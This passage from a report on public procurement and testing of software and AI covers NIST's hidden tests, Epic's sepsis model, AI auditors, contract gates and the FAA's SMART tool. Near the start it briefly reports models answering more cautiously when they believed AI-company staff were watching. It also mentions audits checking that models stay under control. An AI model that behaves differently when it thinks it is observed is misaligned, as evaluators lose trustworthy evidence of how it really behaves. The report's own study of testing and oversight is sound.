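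GAO could find out what the contractors had seen because the detection office wrote down its rehearsals. A buyer of a language model usually can't find out what the model was trained on, and the vendor may not know either. But testers can replace a contaminated AI test more easily, because new programming problems cost far less than new samples of weapons-grade uranium. Language models have become much better at programming since the study. A model with a contaminated score may still have the ability, so the buyer needs a different test to measure it.

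Some models also show signs of recognising a test. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that researchers at the nonprofit laboratory Transluce found models answering somewhat more cautiously when they believed they were talking to staff of AI companies.

### Keeping the test data hidden

NIST's face recognition evaluations show how to keep a test secret for years. Developers send in working software, and NIST runs it on its own computers, using photographs that developers never receive. The photographs come from government sources such as visa applications, border crossings and police records. Developers don't pay to take part, and NIST publishes each developer's error rates by name.

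Because NIST holds the photographs, it can also investigate questions that vendors might not welcome. For a 2019 report on demographic differences, it ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on more than 18 million images of about 8.5 million people. In tests of whether two photographs showed the same person, many algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. The algorithms differed widely, so a buyer could use the results to choose a better one.

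In 2023 NIST split the work into two programmes, one for recognising people and another for tasks such as estimating age. NIST was still accepting new algorithms and updating its results in 2025.

A hidden test can leak slowly even if nobody sees the data. A developer that submits one version after another learns from each score which changes helped, so NIST limits how often developers may submit. The software a developer submits may also differ from the product it sells. And NIST's results don't cover the camera at an airport gate, the lighting there, or what staff do after a wrong match.

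NIST's method works because the vendor hands over its software. Most sellers of large language models won't do that, so a buyer has to send its test questions to the seller and rely on a contract that bans the seller from keeping them. A pump detector is small enough to run on the utility's own computer, so the utility could apply NIST's method using its old sensor recordings.

### The sepsis model

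Hospitals provide an example of a vendor's figures being checked on patients outside the vendor's own data. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, supplied hundreds of American hospitals with a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model gave each patient a score that rose with the estimated risk.

Epic reported in its documents that its sepsis prediction model had an area under the ROC curve of 0.76 to 0.83. A score of 1 means the model always ranks a patient with sepsis above a patient without it, and 0.5 is no better than chance. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported 0.63 for the same model at the University of Michigan's hospital.

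Their study covered 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, in 2,552 of which the patient developed sepsis. At a warning threshold within the range that Epic recommended:

- the model raised an alert for 6,971 stays, or 18% of them;
- about 12% of those alerts were for patients who had sepsis or went on to develop it;
- the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases, or 67%;
- it flagged 183 patients with sepsis, 7% of the total, whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time.

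The last figure compares the model with the baseline. Most of the patients the model caught were already receiving treatment, so it gave doctors much less new information than its 33% detection rate suggests.

Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to the hospital, which Epic expected customers to do before using the model. That is a fair objection to the threshold, but changing the threshold cannot change the area under the curve. The two sides also defined sepsis differently. Epic trained the model partly on billing codes, which record what a hospital charged for, while Wong and colleagues used clinical criteria. A testable requirement would have defined sepsis before the test.

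Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found that the model's accuracy fell to about chance when they counted only scores from before doctors had begun to suspect sepsis. Some of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis came from the doctors' own orders.

Epic revised the model in 2022, so the study's figures don't describe the later version. The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis, made the model rely less on antibiotic orders and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients.

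A tool with a weak score may still help. In a randomised trial in an Ohio emergency department, published by Tarabichi and colleagues in 2022, staff gave antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours when they saw the original model's alerts and 3.0 hours when they did not. The trial was small, with about 600 patients at one hospital. It tested the alerts together with pharmacists who acted on them, so it is better evidence for the combination of alerts and staff than for the model's accuracy.

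### Who does the testing now

An agency that can't run its own tests might hope to rely on a public institution. The four most common arrangements differ in who pays, who sets the test and who publishes the results.

| Institution | Who pays | Who sets the test | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon's operational test office | The defence budget, with programme offices usually paying for tests of their own systems | The armed services' test agencies, with plans that the office approves | The office reports to the Secretary and Congress, and publishes a yearly summary |
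| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The US government | The centre, within the access that companies grant | The centre, for some evaluations |
| UK AI Security Institute | The British government | The institute, within the access that companies grant | The institute, for some evaluations |
| Outside auditors under the 2026 accord | The audited companies hire them | No published rule | No published rule |

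The Pentagon's operational testing office has the strongest legal position. Congress created it in 1983 because the armed services were judging their own weapons, and a major programme generally can't enter full production until the office has reported on its operational tests. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. He said the office duplicated work done elsewhere and the cut would save more than $300 million a year. The office kept its legal duties, so fewer people now have to review the same tests. Its powers don't extend beyond the Pentagon, and no similar office covers civilian agencies as a whole.

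The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025) is part of NIST, and the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) is part of Britain's technology ministry. Both have technical staff and public funding, but rely largely on developers' cooperation for early access to models. They study general-purpose models, with a focus on security risks such as help with cyberattacks. A water district can learn from their work whether a chatbot is easy to misuse, but not whether a tool for detecting pump faults works.

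Secrecy limits how much other agencies can use such work, because they can't borrow a test method they aren't allowed to read. In August 2026, the White House and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reviewed a framework for evaluating AI models, which the White House decided not to publish. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" (Fortune, 2026), though there may be a security reason for it.

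The newest arrangement is also the least settled. On 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the year, according to the White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) adds that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The dated commitments also don't require anyone to publish the auditors' findings.

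A company that hires its own auditor can hire a different one next time, which weakens the auditor's financial independence. Anthropic arranged to pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors, though her firm sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter accreditation.

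Managerial independence is in dispute too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared losing trade secrets. Under one proposal, company staff would watch the evaluators work. The concern about trade secrets is real, but information about how a model works can be both a trade secret and evidence of a risk.

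Amodei has said that Anthropic could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, was doubtful and told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". She and Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, also worry that auditors who work in the company's offices will make friends there and find it harder to criticise. Chiodo still wants auditors to have access to staff, because he thinks a million documents alone would be useless to them. Rotating the auditors might ease this tension, but it would remove people who have learned how the company works.

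Even a very good audit under the accord would cover only part of what an infrastructure buyer needs to know. The companies have promised to monitor whether their models stay under control, for example by not entering computer systems in unexpected ways. A grid operator also needs to know how often a forecast built on the model is wrong in a storm.

### Slow tests and old versions

Vendors object that independent tests take so long that the product tested is no longer sold by the time the results appear. The sepsis study supports this objection. Its last patients left hospital in 2019, the results came out in June 2021, and Epic changed the model the next year. Krywko writes that AI systems change faster than the methods for auditing them.

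The harm from a delay depends on what the agency uses in the meantime. Final testing of the radiation detectors was due to end in September 2008 but continued until November 2010. The old monitors screened cargo throughout, and the extra time exposed faults that would otherwise have reached every port. If a hospital has no working method for catching a dangerous condition, patients could die during a two-year wait, and a limited trial with close supervision may be better than waiting for a perfect test.

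Deadlines are a poor reason for testing less. In a review of independent software checking, the National Academies observed that critical deadlines and tight budgets can push managers to cut it, even though large changes made under a deadline call for more. The detection office also cut its testing when it kept weak masking materials to meet its certification date.

Much of the slowness comes from setting up a test, which an agency has to do only once. A utility that kept its test ready could run a new version of the pump detector through it in an afternoon. NIST's evaluations work similarly, with a permanent test that can be run on new software. Field work takes longer, though Customs made a second attempt with revised software only about five months after the suspended test of February 2009.

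Repeating a hidden test can't replace months of service with real users, so the agency can also ask the vendor to keep one version unchanged throughout a trial. If the vendor responds to a bad result by saying the latest version fixes the problem, that is a new capability claim, and the agency can run the same hidden test on that version before accepting the claim.

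## Milestones, payment and acceptance

A test result protects an agency only if it changes what the agency does next, and a buyer's strongest response is usually to stop paying. Contracts tie payment to results through milestones, which are checkpoints where an agency reviews the work and often pays an instalment. An activity milestone marks completed work, such as a design review or the installation of a program at every site, while a capability milestone marks measured performance. If the water utility paid its vendor for installing the detector on all 200 pumps, the vendor could collect the instalment even if the software never found a fault. The vendor could not collect it for such software if payment depended on giving a week's notice of faults the fitters had missed.

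Agencies need some activity milestones because nobody can test software before it exists. They make a mistake when they treat reaching a milestone as evidence that the system works, as the FAA and IBM did when they reported good progress because IBM had reached the last "build" of its software.

### Earned value

Agencies often track large projects by earned value, which measures progress as the budgeted cost of the work completed. GAO's *What EVM Is* gives the example of a contractor that agrees to lay 4 miles of railway track in 4 weeks for $4 million, so each mile is worth $1 million. After 3 weeks, the contractor has spent $2 million, which is $1 million less than planned. But it has laid only 1 mile, so its earned value is $1 million. At that rate, the whole line will cost $8 million and take 12 weeks.

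The method is good at exposing slow and expensive work. It suits a four-mile railway, where each finished mile is a quarter of what the buyer wants, better than it suits software, where a finished quarter of a program may do nothing.

Suppose a neighbouring utility commissions its own pump-fault detector for $100,000. It budgets $30,000 for connecting the sensors, $30,000 for cleaning the data, $20,000 for the operators' screens and $20,000 for the model that spots faults. Once the contractor has finished everything except the model, on time and on budget, earned value stands at 80% and the project looks healthy, but nobody yet knows whether a model can find a failing pump in that data.

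GAO lists formal inspections and demonstrations among the ways to decide when a task has earned its value. The neighbour could withhold half the credit for every task until the whole detector passes a test on recordings that were not used to build it, which would put earned value at 40%. It would be better for the contractor to build a crude model first, because if that fails, spending the other $80,000 may be a waste.

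Rework can also make the earned-value figure overstate progress. IBM rewrote each line of its en-route software once on average. If programmers finish a task in spring and rewrite its code in autumn, the task keeps its earned value unless somebody deducts it.

### Checkpoints that are easier than the contract

A capability milestone can also mislead if it is much easier to meet than the contract's requirements. IBM passed a checkpoint with 62 consoles, while its contract required 210. Starting with easier checkpoints and building up to a hard one is sensible, but the FAA planned to accept the system after tests that left out some key functions.

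An agency can guard against this by printing the contract's figure beside the checkpoint's figure in every progress report. A manager who reads "62 consoles of 210" is less likely to think the project has recovered. The last checkpoint before acceptance should match the contract in full.

### Rewriting the test in order to pass it

The right standard doesn't help if testers can lower it during the test. SBInet was a plan for a "virtual fence" of radars, cameras and ground sensors along the American border, with Boeing as the main contractor. GAO's *Secure Border Initiative* (2010) examined tests that Boeing ran in late 2008 and early 2009 while government staff watched.

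Testers departed from 223 of the 311 test procedures Boeing had written in advance (72%), including all 12 for the complete system. Some changes were trivial, such as the colour of an indicator light. Others defeated the purpose of the test. In one case, GAO found, testers crossed out a step confirming that sensor detections had arrived and wrote by hand that they had not tested those sensors. In another, they cut a radar's scan to a small area chosen beforehand, ignored everything outside it and recorded a pass. A separate contractor the government had hired to check the work reported this. In April 2009 the government's programme office complained to Boeing that the changes to the system tests looked designed to produce a pass.

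Boeing said the original procedures were wrong. Nextgov's *Watchdog criticizes Homeland Security's IT management of border initiative* (2010) quotes Boeing executive Roger Krone telling Congress that "we didn't have the test procedures right to begin with" and that the early requirements were poorly defined. He had a point, since one procedure meant to check that idle workstations locked themselves after 20 minutes set the pass mark at 15 minutes and told testers to look for a setting of 3. Government witnesses generally approved the changes on the spot, under an unwritten understanding with Boeing. The programme office blamed its own hurried schedule, which had led it to skip some rehearsals.

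The defect count was harder to dismiss. Testers recorded 1,333 defects between March 2008 and July 2009. The number still open rose from 24 to 168 by August 2008, as expected early in testing, and fell to 103 by October. It then climbed to 330 in March 2009 because testers were finding defects faster than Boeing fixed them. About 60% of the defects had no priority rating, so the programme office could not tell how many mattered.

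Border Patrol agents then tried the system for a week. They thought its display was much better than their existing displays, but its cameras had half the range of the mobile units they already used. Programme officials blamed some of the complaints on unfamiliarity, although the agents had received two days of training and knew the older equipment.

The rewritten tests hid the problems only temporarily. In February 2009 a department review board postponed installation at one site because of five serious defects, including crashing workstations and towers that swayed too much in bad weather. The department canceled the original plan for SBInet in January 2011. Honest component tests might have exposed some of the problems earlier, when they were cheaper to fix.

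Test procedures contain mistakes, so forbidding all changes would be unworkable. An agency can let testers correct a step but require written approval from outside the programme office for any change to the pass mark, the area covered or the requirement under test. Testers should then repeat the whole procedure, and the agency should keep the original result on file.

### Warnings that could not stop a launch

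HealthCare.gov, the federal website for buying health insurance, opened on 1 October 2013 and began to fail within two hours. Only six people managed to choose a plan that day. The agency in charge, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), had received 18 detailed written warnings between July 2011 and July 2013, according to the inspector general's office at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG, 2017).

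CMS had plenty of checkpoints, and the project missed most of them without consequence:

- CMS moved a readiness review from March 2013 to September, according to GAO's *Healthcare.gov* (2014), and opened the site without verifying that it met its performance requirements.
- CMS's own rules required an end-to-end test, which checks that all the parts work together. GAO found that nobody had run one before the launch.
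- In September an independent reviewer reported 45 critical and 324 serious errors in the main system's code, and no evidence that anyone was correcting them.
- None of the main system's 14 test plans had detailed criteria for passing or failing.
- A month before the launch, CMS asked for a live demonstration of the application form, and the contractor, CGI Federal, showed screenshots. CGI Federal later staged two live demonstrations that succeeded, but neither showed how the site would cope with 250,000 visitors at once.
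- The agency's security chief objected on 24 September that security testing was incomplete. Three days later the head of CMS signed a six-month permit to operate.

HHS OIG found no sign that the agency's leaders had ever formally discussed a delay. Some staff wrongly believed the law set the opening date, when it required only that insurance cover begin by 1 January 2014. Others feared a delay would help opponents in Congress repeal the law. CGI Federal did not ask for more time because the White House had publicly committed to the date. Bad news had also become so common that it no longer alarmed anyone.

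The decision to open the site looks less reckless in hindsight. CMS and its contractors had it working for large numbers of people within two months, and 5.4 million people chose a plan in the first enrolment period. One CMS official described the launch as a test. A shop or an insurance website may survive that approach, though with serious losses, but a utility that tested a pump controller the same way could leave a district without water.

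The FAA has also moved projects to later phases before they met the criteria, according to a 1987 GAO review of the agency's purchases, which found that all 11 major systems then ran late or over budget. That doesn't prove that skipping the criteria caused the delays and overruns, since large projects often run late anyway. In 2024 GAO found that the agency's oversight council had approved three projects for their next phase after reviewing only some of the required documents.

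A gate is effective when the agency decides in advance what it will do if the system fails. The contract or project plan should name the official who can withhold approval, describe the alternative, and schedule the review early enough to leave time for it. CMS, for instance, could have opened the site in a few states first. One official later called opening it to the whole country on the first day "a crazy idea".

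### Buying in bulk before the system works

Concurrency, the overlap of development, testing and production, makes it harder for an agency to reject a system because the money is already committed. One example is the FAA's purchase of Mode S, a radar and data link that locates aircraft more precisely and lets controllers and pilots exchange messages. Hecker (1990), in *FAA Encountering Problems in Acquiring Major Automated Systems*, testified for GAO that the FAA signed a production contract for 137 units in 1984 without adequately developing or testing the system.

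FAA officials knew of technical problems by February 1987 but did not warn the contractors, Westinghouse and Unisys, that they might lose the contract until June 1989. In October 1988, when the contractors had not successfully produced any of the first 137 units, the FAA decided to spend more than $1 billion on another 259. In 1985 it had planned to add only 60, for about $120 million, according to GAO. By April 1990 the FAA had spent $145 million and received nothing, and it expected the first fully capable unit in April 1993, five years late.

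Concurrency is expensive because a fault found late must be corrected in every unit already built. Suppose a fault costs $1 million to design out and $100,000 per unit to correct. The total is about $1 million if testers find the fault in a prototype, $14.7 million if they find it after the factory has built 137 units, and $40.6 million after 396.

The FAA avoided the largest of these bills. According to GAO, it had not yet signed a contract for the extra 259 units, which it expected to do in late 1992, and the Department of Transportation agreed to hold off until it had justified the purchase. The FAA also audited the existing contract and concluded that the system had no serious design flaws and that continuing was the cheapest option. The FAA was judging its own purchase, so that conclusion deserves some caution, but it may well have been right, because finishing a late system after six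 years of payments can cost less than starting again.

Concurrency is attractive when old equipment is failing because it can bring the new equipment into service years earlier. GAO did not oppose every overlap. Drawing on the Air Force's troubled B-1B bomber, it said in 1987 that testing and development should be "reasonably complete" before production of any system that advances the state of the art. A proven product carries less risk. The Department of Transportation now plans to replace up to 612 radars by June 2028 with models already on the market. Carey's *FAA 'Sunsets' Mode S Radar Upgrade Program* reports that the FAA is phasing out a later upgrade of Mode S equipment that ran late and well over budget.

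Deploying software before testing is finished can be risky even when the vendor can send a correction to every site at almost no cost, because most of the agency's commitment is outside the software. If the water utility dismisses fitters and cancels inspections while it is still testing the detector, a software update will not restore the staff or the inspections.

### Readiness levels and knowledge gates

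Agencies have two established ways to judge whether a technology is ready for a bigger commitment. The first is technology readiness levels, a scale that NASA devised in the 1970s and that now has nine steps.

| Level | Meaning | The pump detector at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Basic principles, then a concept, then proof that the concept can work | An engineer shows that vibration changes before a pump fails |
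| 4 | Parts work in a laboratory | The model spots faults that technicians staged on a bench |
| 5–6 | Parts, then a prototype, work in realistic surroundings | A prototype spots faults on working pumps at a test site |
| 7 | A prototype works in the real operating environment | It spots faults on some of the utility's own pumps |
| 8 | The finished system passes its tests | The product passes the utility's acceptance test |
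| 9 | The system has proved itself in service | It has warned of real breakdowns for a year |

The scale helps agencies spot claims that skip steps, such as a brochure that offers bench results as proof of performance in service. It records where a system has worked but not how well, so a prototype that found a third of the faults on the utility's own pumps could still reach level 7. A level also applies only to a particular use. Software proven on clean-water pumps may drop several levels when a vendor offers it for sewage pumps.

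GAO has long urged agencies to add knowledge-based gates and to pass each one before committing the next large sum. Before development starts, the buyer should know that the key technologies work in a realistic environment and that the available time and money are enough to meet the requirement. The FAA would have failed this gate with Mode S in 1984. Midway through development, the buyer should know that the design is stable, preferably from a working prototype of the whole system. Before production, it should know that the manufacturer can make the product reliably at the expected cost.

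GAO developed these gates mainly for weapons and other hardware. Software is easy to copy, so a software buyer can replace the production gate with a rollout gate that checks whether the system still works at a second and third site, with different staff and older equipment.

### What AI adds to the gates

At the start, the utility needs to know how many pumps have working sensors, how long the gaps in the readings are, and whether maintenance records show when each fault began. If 40 pumps have dead sensors, even the best model will miss their faults. The utility can check all of this before it talks to a vendor, and it should include the cost of repairing the sensors in its price comparison.

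The agency also has to test one fixed version of the product. A version number may not be enough to identify it, because its behaviour depends on the model, the alarm threshold, the instructions its developers gave it and any outside service it calls. The contract should list all of these and treat a change to any of them as a new version. A vendor that builds on another company's language model may be unable to promise that the model will stay the same. The agency can then ask for a dated copy of the model that will stay available throughout the test, or treat the result as expiring when the model changes.

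The agency needs a rule for which gate an updated version goes back to. Engineers already rerun old tests after a repair to check that it has broken nothing else, which is called regression testing. CGI Federal told CMS in November 2013 that it did not have time to correct and retest every defect before each release. For a pump detector, a change to the colour of a warning needs only a quick check, while a retrained model should repeat the full test on hidden recordings. A new function, such as permission to stop a pump, should start at the first gate.

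### Four ways to pay

The form of the contract decides how much a vendor loses if its claim turns out to be overstated.

| Form | What the agency pays for | Who pays for overruns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-reimbursable | The vendor's allowable costs, whether or not the system works | The agency | Failure costs the vendor little |
| Fixed price | The product described in the contract | The vendor, unless the agency changes the requirements | Instalments may fall due before anything works |
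| Payment per accepted increment | Each part that passes its test | The vendor, for that part | The vendor can deliver the easy parts and be paid for them |
| Competing prototypes | Trial versions from two or more vendors | The agency pays for the losers too | Prototypes may avoid the hardest conditions |

Cost-reimbursable contracts make sense for research, where nobody can predict the cost and a sensible vendor would refuse a fixed price, but they give a buyer little protection against an overstated claim. CMS used one for HealthCare.gov because it did not yet know how many states or people the site would serve. Its commitments for the main system rose from $56 million to more than $209 million. CMS paid CGI Federal $12.5 million in fees and refused about $267,000. A penalty is hardest to use when the buyer most needs the vendor's help. GAO found that CMS had considered withholding fees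 before the launch but chose to concentrate on meeting the date.

A price ceiling does not solve this by itself. The Mode S contract had a ceiling of $271 million, yet the FAA paid out more than half of it before any unit arrived. In early 1990 the contracting officer stopped the payments. The FAA resumed them in April after agreeing to a later schedule and less capable interim units. It thereby gave up its strongest leverage in return for new promises.

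Options can limit how much an agency commits to buying at first. GAO reported that the FAA's contract for a ground radar covered 17 units and let the agency buy up to 26 more at fixed prices. Such an option helps only if it stays open until the test results are in.

Competing prototypes let an agency compare two vendors' results under identical conditions, which it can rarely do otherwise. The FAA held such a contest before it chose SMART. But a contest does not guarantee a finished design. Hecker testified that during the design competition for the Advanced Automation System, the FAA added requirements, contract costs doubled and the schedule slipped by a year.

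### Do strict terms drive vendors away?

A vendor whose payment depends on success will charge for the risk of failure. Suppose the water utility holds back half of its $60,000 annual fee until the detector passes. To expect the same income, a vendor that is 90% sure of passing would have to raise its price to about $63,000, and one that is 50% sure would have to raise it to $80,000. The vendor with the most reason to trust its product needs the smallest increase, so the bids give the utility some evidence about the vendors' claims.

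A vendor may doubt the buyer as well as its own product, which this reasoning overlooks. A good detector can fail because the utility's sensors are worse than described or because a fitter records the wrong fault, and a small company with good software may be unable to wait a year for $30,000. Those vendors will stay away from strict contracts, and the agency will never learn what it missed. An agency will keep more of them competing if it pays a modest sum for taking part in each test, whatever the result, defines the fault clearly, and agrees with them on who will settle disputes.

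Generous payment terms do not guarantee competition either. CMS received few bids for HealthCare.gov's main system even though it promised to cover the contractor's costs, but the funding and specifications were also uncertain. This is only one case, but it suggests that vendors care about clear requirements as well as the form of payment.

### What small increments can and cannot do

Buying a system in small parts, and paying for each after it passes a test, limits how much an agency can lose before it learns whether the vendor's claims are true. The FAA had better results with the Display System Replacement after it reduced the project's scope and postponed the new functions. After 2013, CMS similarly reduced the features planned for the second enrolment period, tested them extensively and postponed any that were not ready.

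Both recoveries had other causes, including more attention from senior officials and software that the agencies had already paid for. Surveys usually find that small software projects succeed more often than large ones, but small projects are often small because the problem was easy.

Incremental delivery also fails if the agency does not test each part. CMS adopted incremental development for HealthCare.gov before the launch, but the parts arrived late, some testers lacked suitable computers, and nobody tested the whole system before the public used it. SBInet's builders also worked in blocks, and GAO found that its scope kept shrinking, partly because the programme was trying to meet ambitious deployment dates. An agency that accepts increments should therefore keep a list of what the original contract promised and cross off only the items that have passed testing.

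Some faults appear only at full scale. The FAA would probably have learned little from a test of ten consoles about whether 210 could run together. For systems like that, the agency can schedule the riskiest increments first, so that the vendor has to attempt the hardest part before the agency has spent much.

### A schedule of gates for the pump detector

The water utility wants timely notice of at least 16 of its 20 yearly faults, up from 12 now, with at most four extra unnecessary visits a month. Suppose it has three years of sensor readings covering 60 faults, 24 of which staff missed. It could then write this schedule into the contract.

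| Gate | Entry test | Exit threshold | Payment | Stop rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Paper check, before signing | The vendor names a fixed version and hands over its full test report | The software can read at least 180 of the 200 pumps | None | The vendor refuses a hidden test |
| 2. Hidden recordings, one month | Both sides have signed the definition of a fault, and the vendor has seen none of the recordings | A week's notice of at least 12 of the 24 missed faults, and at most 144 false alarms over the three years | $5,000, pass or fail | Any miss. No second attempt on the same recordings |
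| 3. Live data, three months, with nobody acting on the alarms | The version is the one that passed gate 2 | At most 12 false alarms, judged at the monthly inspections | $5,000, pass or fail | Any miss, or an unannounced change of version |
| 4. First year of service | Staff have had training, and monthly inspections continue | Timely notice of at least 64 of 80 faults, counting the recordings and the year together, and at most 48 extra pointless visits | $2,500 a month, then $30,000 on acceptance | Timely notice of 12 or fewer of the year's 20 faults, or a 49th pointless visit |

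The second gate is the main test of detection. A detector that could catch only a quarter of the missed faults would pass it less than 1% of the time, and one that could catch 70% would pass about 99% of the time. One exactly at the threshold would pass 58% of the time. The agency should tell vendors before they bid that a borderline product has close to an even chance of failing.

Three months of live data provide little evidence about detection, because staff would miss only about two faults in that time, but they are enough to measure false alarms. A detector with twice the false alarm rate the contract allows would pass about once in 200 attempts. The test uses the monthly inspections to decide which alarms were false, so it requires no extra visits.

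The fourth gate pools the year's results with the recordings because 20 faults are too few to judge a detector by. A detector that truly gave the utility notice of 80% of faults would miss the target of 16 in more than a third of years. The year's stop rule is deliberately looser than the contract, so a sound detector would trigger it about 3% of the time. However, a useless detector would still pass it about 42% of the time, so the rule can only back up the earlier gate.

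The utility loses $5,000 if it stops at the second gate and $10,000 if it stops at the third. If it stops at the end of the first year, it loses $40,000 plus the cost of the wasted visits. But the gates also delay a good detector by four months. In that time, a detector that only just met the contract would have saved a net $12,000, and one that caught every missed fault would have saved $52,000. A utility with strong evidence from a similar neighbour could reasonably shorten the third gate.

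Each new version goes back to the second gate, using recordings that the vendor has not yet been scored on. The utility records about 20 new faults a year, so it can run a full retest only every few years unless its neighbours share their recordings. Until it can run one, it should keep using the version that passed.

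## Field trials and the FAA's SMART tool

In its third gate, the pump detector runs on live data for three months while nobody acts on its alarms, which is an example of shadow operation. In a field trial, staff act on the software's output to gather evidence, but only in part of the service, and they keep the old way of working ready. Deployment begins when the tool becomes part of the agency's normal work.

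Shadow operation, in which nobody acts on the software's output, is the cleanest way to score forecasts. Suppose traffic-planning software predicts at noon that 60 aircraft will enter a block of airspace at 5 pm, and the block can take 45. If nobody acts, testers can count the aircraft at 5 pm and check the forecast. If planners move 20 flights elsewhere, about 40 aircraft arrive, and nobody can tell whether the warning was correct.

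Agencies need a field trial to learn whether planners will take the advice, whether the flights they move will crowd another block, and whether passengers will arrive any earlier, because shadow operation can't show these things. In 2026 the FAA planned a field trial for SMART, its AI traffic-planning tool, and then extended the tool to the whole country before the trial period ended.

### What a trial needs to count as evidence

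A badly designed trial can produce a good result for a useless tool. If officials track 20 independent measures, and the tool has a 5% chance of looking good on each, it has a 64% chance of looking good on at least one, which officials may then report in good faith. To prevent this, the agency should write down its measures and thresholds before the trial starts.

The trial also needs a comparison group of flights, days or places where staff work without the tool. Comparing results with the months before the trial doesn't work for air traffic, because delays depend so much on the weather. Any software introduced between a stormy August and a calm October would appear to reduce delays. One solution is to decide at random whether staff receive each recommendation the tool makes. Another is to introduce the tool at one site after another in random order, and compare the sites that have it with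 those still waiting.

Someone outside the programme office should hold the data and write the report, as the radiation detector tests showed. That evaluator needs the complete log, including the recommendations that staff rejected.

Finally, a stop rule sets in advance which results will end the trial and which official must act on them. It should cover good results as well as bad ones, because an agency that can expand a tool whenever the figures look favourable will tend to do so when they look good by chance.

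### From contest to national use

SMART stands for Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories. The Air Current, a trade publication, reported that FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford was leading the project personally and that three companies were competing for it. They were Palantir, which sells data-analysis software; Thales, a French aerospace and defence group; and Air Space Intelligence (ASI), a startup in Boston.

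Officials' early descriptions of SMART were ambitious. AeroXplorer's *The US Is Building an AI Brain for Its Skies* quotes Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy promising that it would alert controllers to a conflict between two flights up to two hours ahead, in time to resolve it. Existing software gave 15 minutes. The first version of AERA, a similar system promised in the 1980s, would have looked about 20 minutes ahead. In April, Flying Magazine reported that SMART could predict airspace conditions days, weeks or months in advance, and that Congress had not yet provided dedicated money to deploy it.

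On 22 June 2026 the FAA chose ASI for a contract that Reuters' *US FAA taps ASI for software overhaul to improve flight schedules* (2026) put at $875 million over 12 years. The contract covers two systems. Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS) will become the main software of the FAA's national command centre, which balances traffic against capacity. SMART is an addition that uses FMDS data to plan schedules and routes before aircraft depart. An FAA official told Guisbond, a reporter at The Air Current, that SMART would begin "operational validation" in the autumn and be fully implemented by the end of 2028.

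The FAA began using SMART on 21 September, in a limited mode, for flights at the three airports that serve Washington. Bedford hoped to extend it after a 90-day test, according to a Politico article that LampLighter (2026) reposted in part as *Inside Airlines' Panic as FAA Pushed New AI Tool*. The agency extended SMART to the airspace of all 22 en-route centres on 10 November, after 50 days. A 90-day test would have lasted until 20 December and included Thanksgiving, one of the busiest travel periods of the year.

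The November extension ended the arrangement in which only one region had the tool. The FAA could reasonably describe the extension as another early stage, since the project still has two years to run on the June timetable. However, if three or four centres had joined each month in random order, there would have been a comparison group for about half a year.

### What SMART does and does not do

Airlines often schedule more flights into an airport or a stretch of airspace than it can handle, so some delay is certain before anyone takes off. Storms make this worse. Ortutay and Funk (2026) explain in *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* that the FAA closes large rectangular blocks of airspace around storms, although storms are irregular and often leave gaps that aircraft could safely use. SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic and controller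 staffing, to predict where demand will exceed capacity. Its users then look for other routes or times.

According to *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026), FAA specialists at a SMART centre in Washington review the data and send suggestions to the command centre in Warrenton, Virginia, which passes them to the facilities that run the affected airspace. Local managers then accept or refuse them. Controllers still keep aircraft apart, and the FAA says the tool cannot replace them or take control of an aircraft. Duffy has called the tool essentially "dumb AI". ASI's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, says the human operator is "the decider" and the software does the computation.

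This design limits the harm a bad recommendation can do, and it is much more modest than the conflict notices Duffy described in the spring. But the checks depend on the reviewers' independence. If three reviewers each catch 90% of bad recommendations and their mistakes are unrelated, one in a thousand gets through, but if all three trust the same forecast and make the same mistake, one in ten does. In October more than two dozen members of Congress pointed to research showing that people rely too much on automated advice, particularly when overworked.

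House Democrats also worried that SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information". Hallucination is mainly a fault of language models, and Reuters describes SMART as predictive analytics. A forecasting tool is more likely to make errors that look plausible to everyone involved, such as predicting that a storm will clear a route at four o'clock when it clears at six.

### The claim about 40% of air traffic

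Flying Magazine's *Get SMART* (2026) reports ASI's claim that Flyways, its product for airlines, manages more than 40% of American air traffic. In the FAA's announcement of the award, *MODERN SKIES* (2026), Buckendorf called the technology "commercially proven".

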